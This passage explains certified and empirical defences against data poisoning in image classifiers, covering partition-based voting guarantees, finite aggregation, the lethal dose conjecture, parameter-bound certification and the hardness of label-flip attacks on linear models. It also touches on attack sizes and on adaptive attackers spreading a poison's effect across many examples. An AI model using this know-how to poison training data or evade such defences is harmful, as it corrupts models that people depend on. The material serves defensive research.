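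On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found poisons more effectively when they started from a misclassified test image than from a known poison. Starting from a known poison, they found only 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack kept succeeding. On CIFAR-100, both starting points worked. Having several misclassified images also helps, though a targeted attack normally provides only one. In a trigger attack on a small subset of ImageNet, going from one to ten raised the share of poisons among the flagged images from 49% to 67%.

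Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, and the researchers compared it with faster ways of making a model forget the flagged images. Continuing to train the model on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining. Methods that push the model away from the flagged images also stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy, since most of those images were clean.

The main experiments use published attacks that were not designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knew about it might try to spread the effect over more of the poisons, so that no small group is decisive. The defence also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and by then the attack has already succeeded once.

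### Guarantees from a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change the model's answer. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, so the defence doesn't need testing against attacks adapted to it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by dividing the training set into separate parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part.

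Suppose 50 models classify an image, with 30 votes for the correct class, 12 for the runner-up and 8 for other classes. In the worst case, each corrupted model switches its vote from the correct class to the runner-up. Eight corrupted models change the result to 22 against 20, and the answer stays correct. A ninth makes it 21 against 21. If ties count against the defender, the vote tolerates $r$ corrupted models as long as

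$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Here the largest such $r$ is 8.

The method tolerates fewer altered images than inserted or removed ones. It assigns each image to a part by hashing its contents, so an altered image can end up in a different part from the original. The alteration then removes an image from one part and adds one to another, which can corrupt two models. The 30–12 vote is therefore guaranteed to survive only 4 altered images, while a 1% budget on CIFAR-10 allows 500.

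Using more models can't close this gap. Altering 500 images could corrupt 1,000 models, so the winning class would need a lead of more than 2,000 votes. Even with a unanimous vote, that would take at least 2,001 models, each trained on about 25 of the 50,000 images, and few of them would learn to recognise anything. Even with 50 models, each has only 1,000 images to learn from, so the guarantee reduces accuracy. It also requires extra computation to classify each image.

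On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test images against nine inserted images, or four altered ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models can learn from far fewer examples, the guarantee covered more than 500 insertions. Attacks with this many poisons provably can't succeed on those test images, and real attacks may need many more.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers triggers, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool the models without any poisoned data. A guarantee against nine insertions would not cover the 20-poison checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10, but it would cover the single-poison version. Voting defences are most useful against attacks that small.

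Later work has improved the method without changing its scale. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) divide the data more finely and train each model on a combination of parts, with each part used for several models (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*). A related method, bagging, trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

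The same researchers propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) that if learning to classify an input takes at least $n$ clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisons in a training set of $N$. Tolerating 500 poisons among 50,000 images would then require a model that can learn to classify an input from about 100 clean images. If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and better guarantees will have to come mainly from models that learn from less data.

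*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses bounds on the model's parameters instead of a vote. It tracks a range for each parameter through every step of training, and the final range is certain to contain the trained value whichever permitted changes the attacker makes. If every model within these ranges gives the same answer, none of those changes can alter it. The paper demonstrates the method on tasks from autonomous driving and medical imaging.

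Even for much simpler models, it is difficult to measure how many changes an attacker needs. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to find the smallest number of labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits the data and misclassifies the target. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time as the dataset grows. They studied attackers who change labels but not images, so their results don't apply directly to clean-label attacks.

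They therefore calculate lower and upper limits. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, find the exact minimum for each and add the results. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong. This count is an upper limit because changing those examples' labels would make the data consistent with a classifier that misclassifies the target.

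Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to about 31% of the training examples. In one case, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough to let a handwritten 0 pass as a 4. Most of the average lower limits were close to zero, so they guarantee almost nothing for a typical input. On a census dataset of 80,136 examples, the lower limit averaged 87 and the upper limit 2,542, but the lower limit was zero for more than half of the test points.

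An attack may fail even when the upper limit is low. On the digit dataset, which had the lowest average upper limit, making the suggested label changes and retraining produced the attacker's answer in only 17% of cases. Many linear classifiers can fit the same data, and ordinary training often found one that still classified the target correctly.
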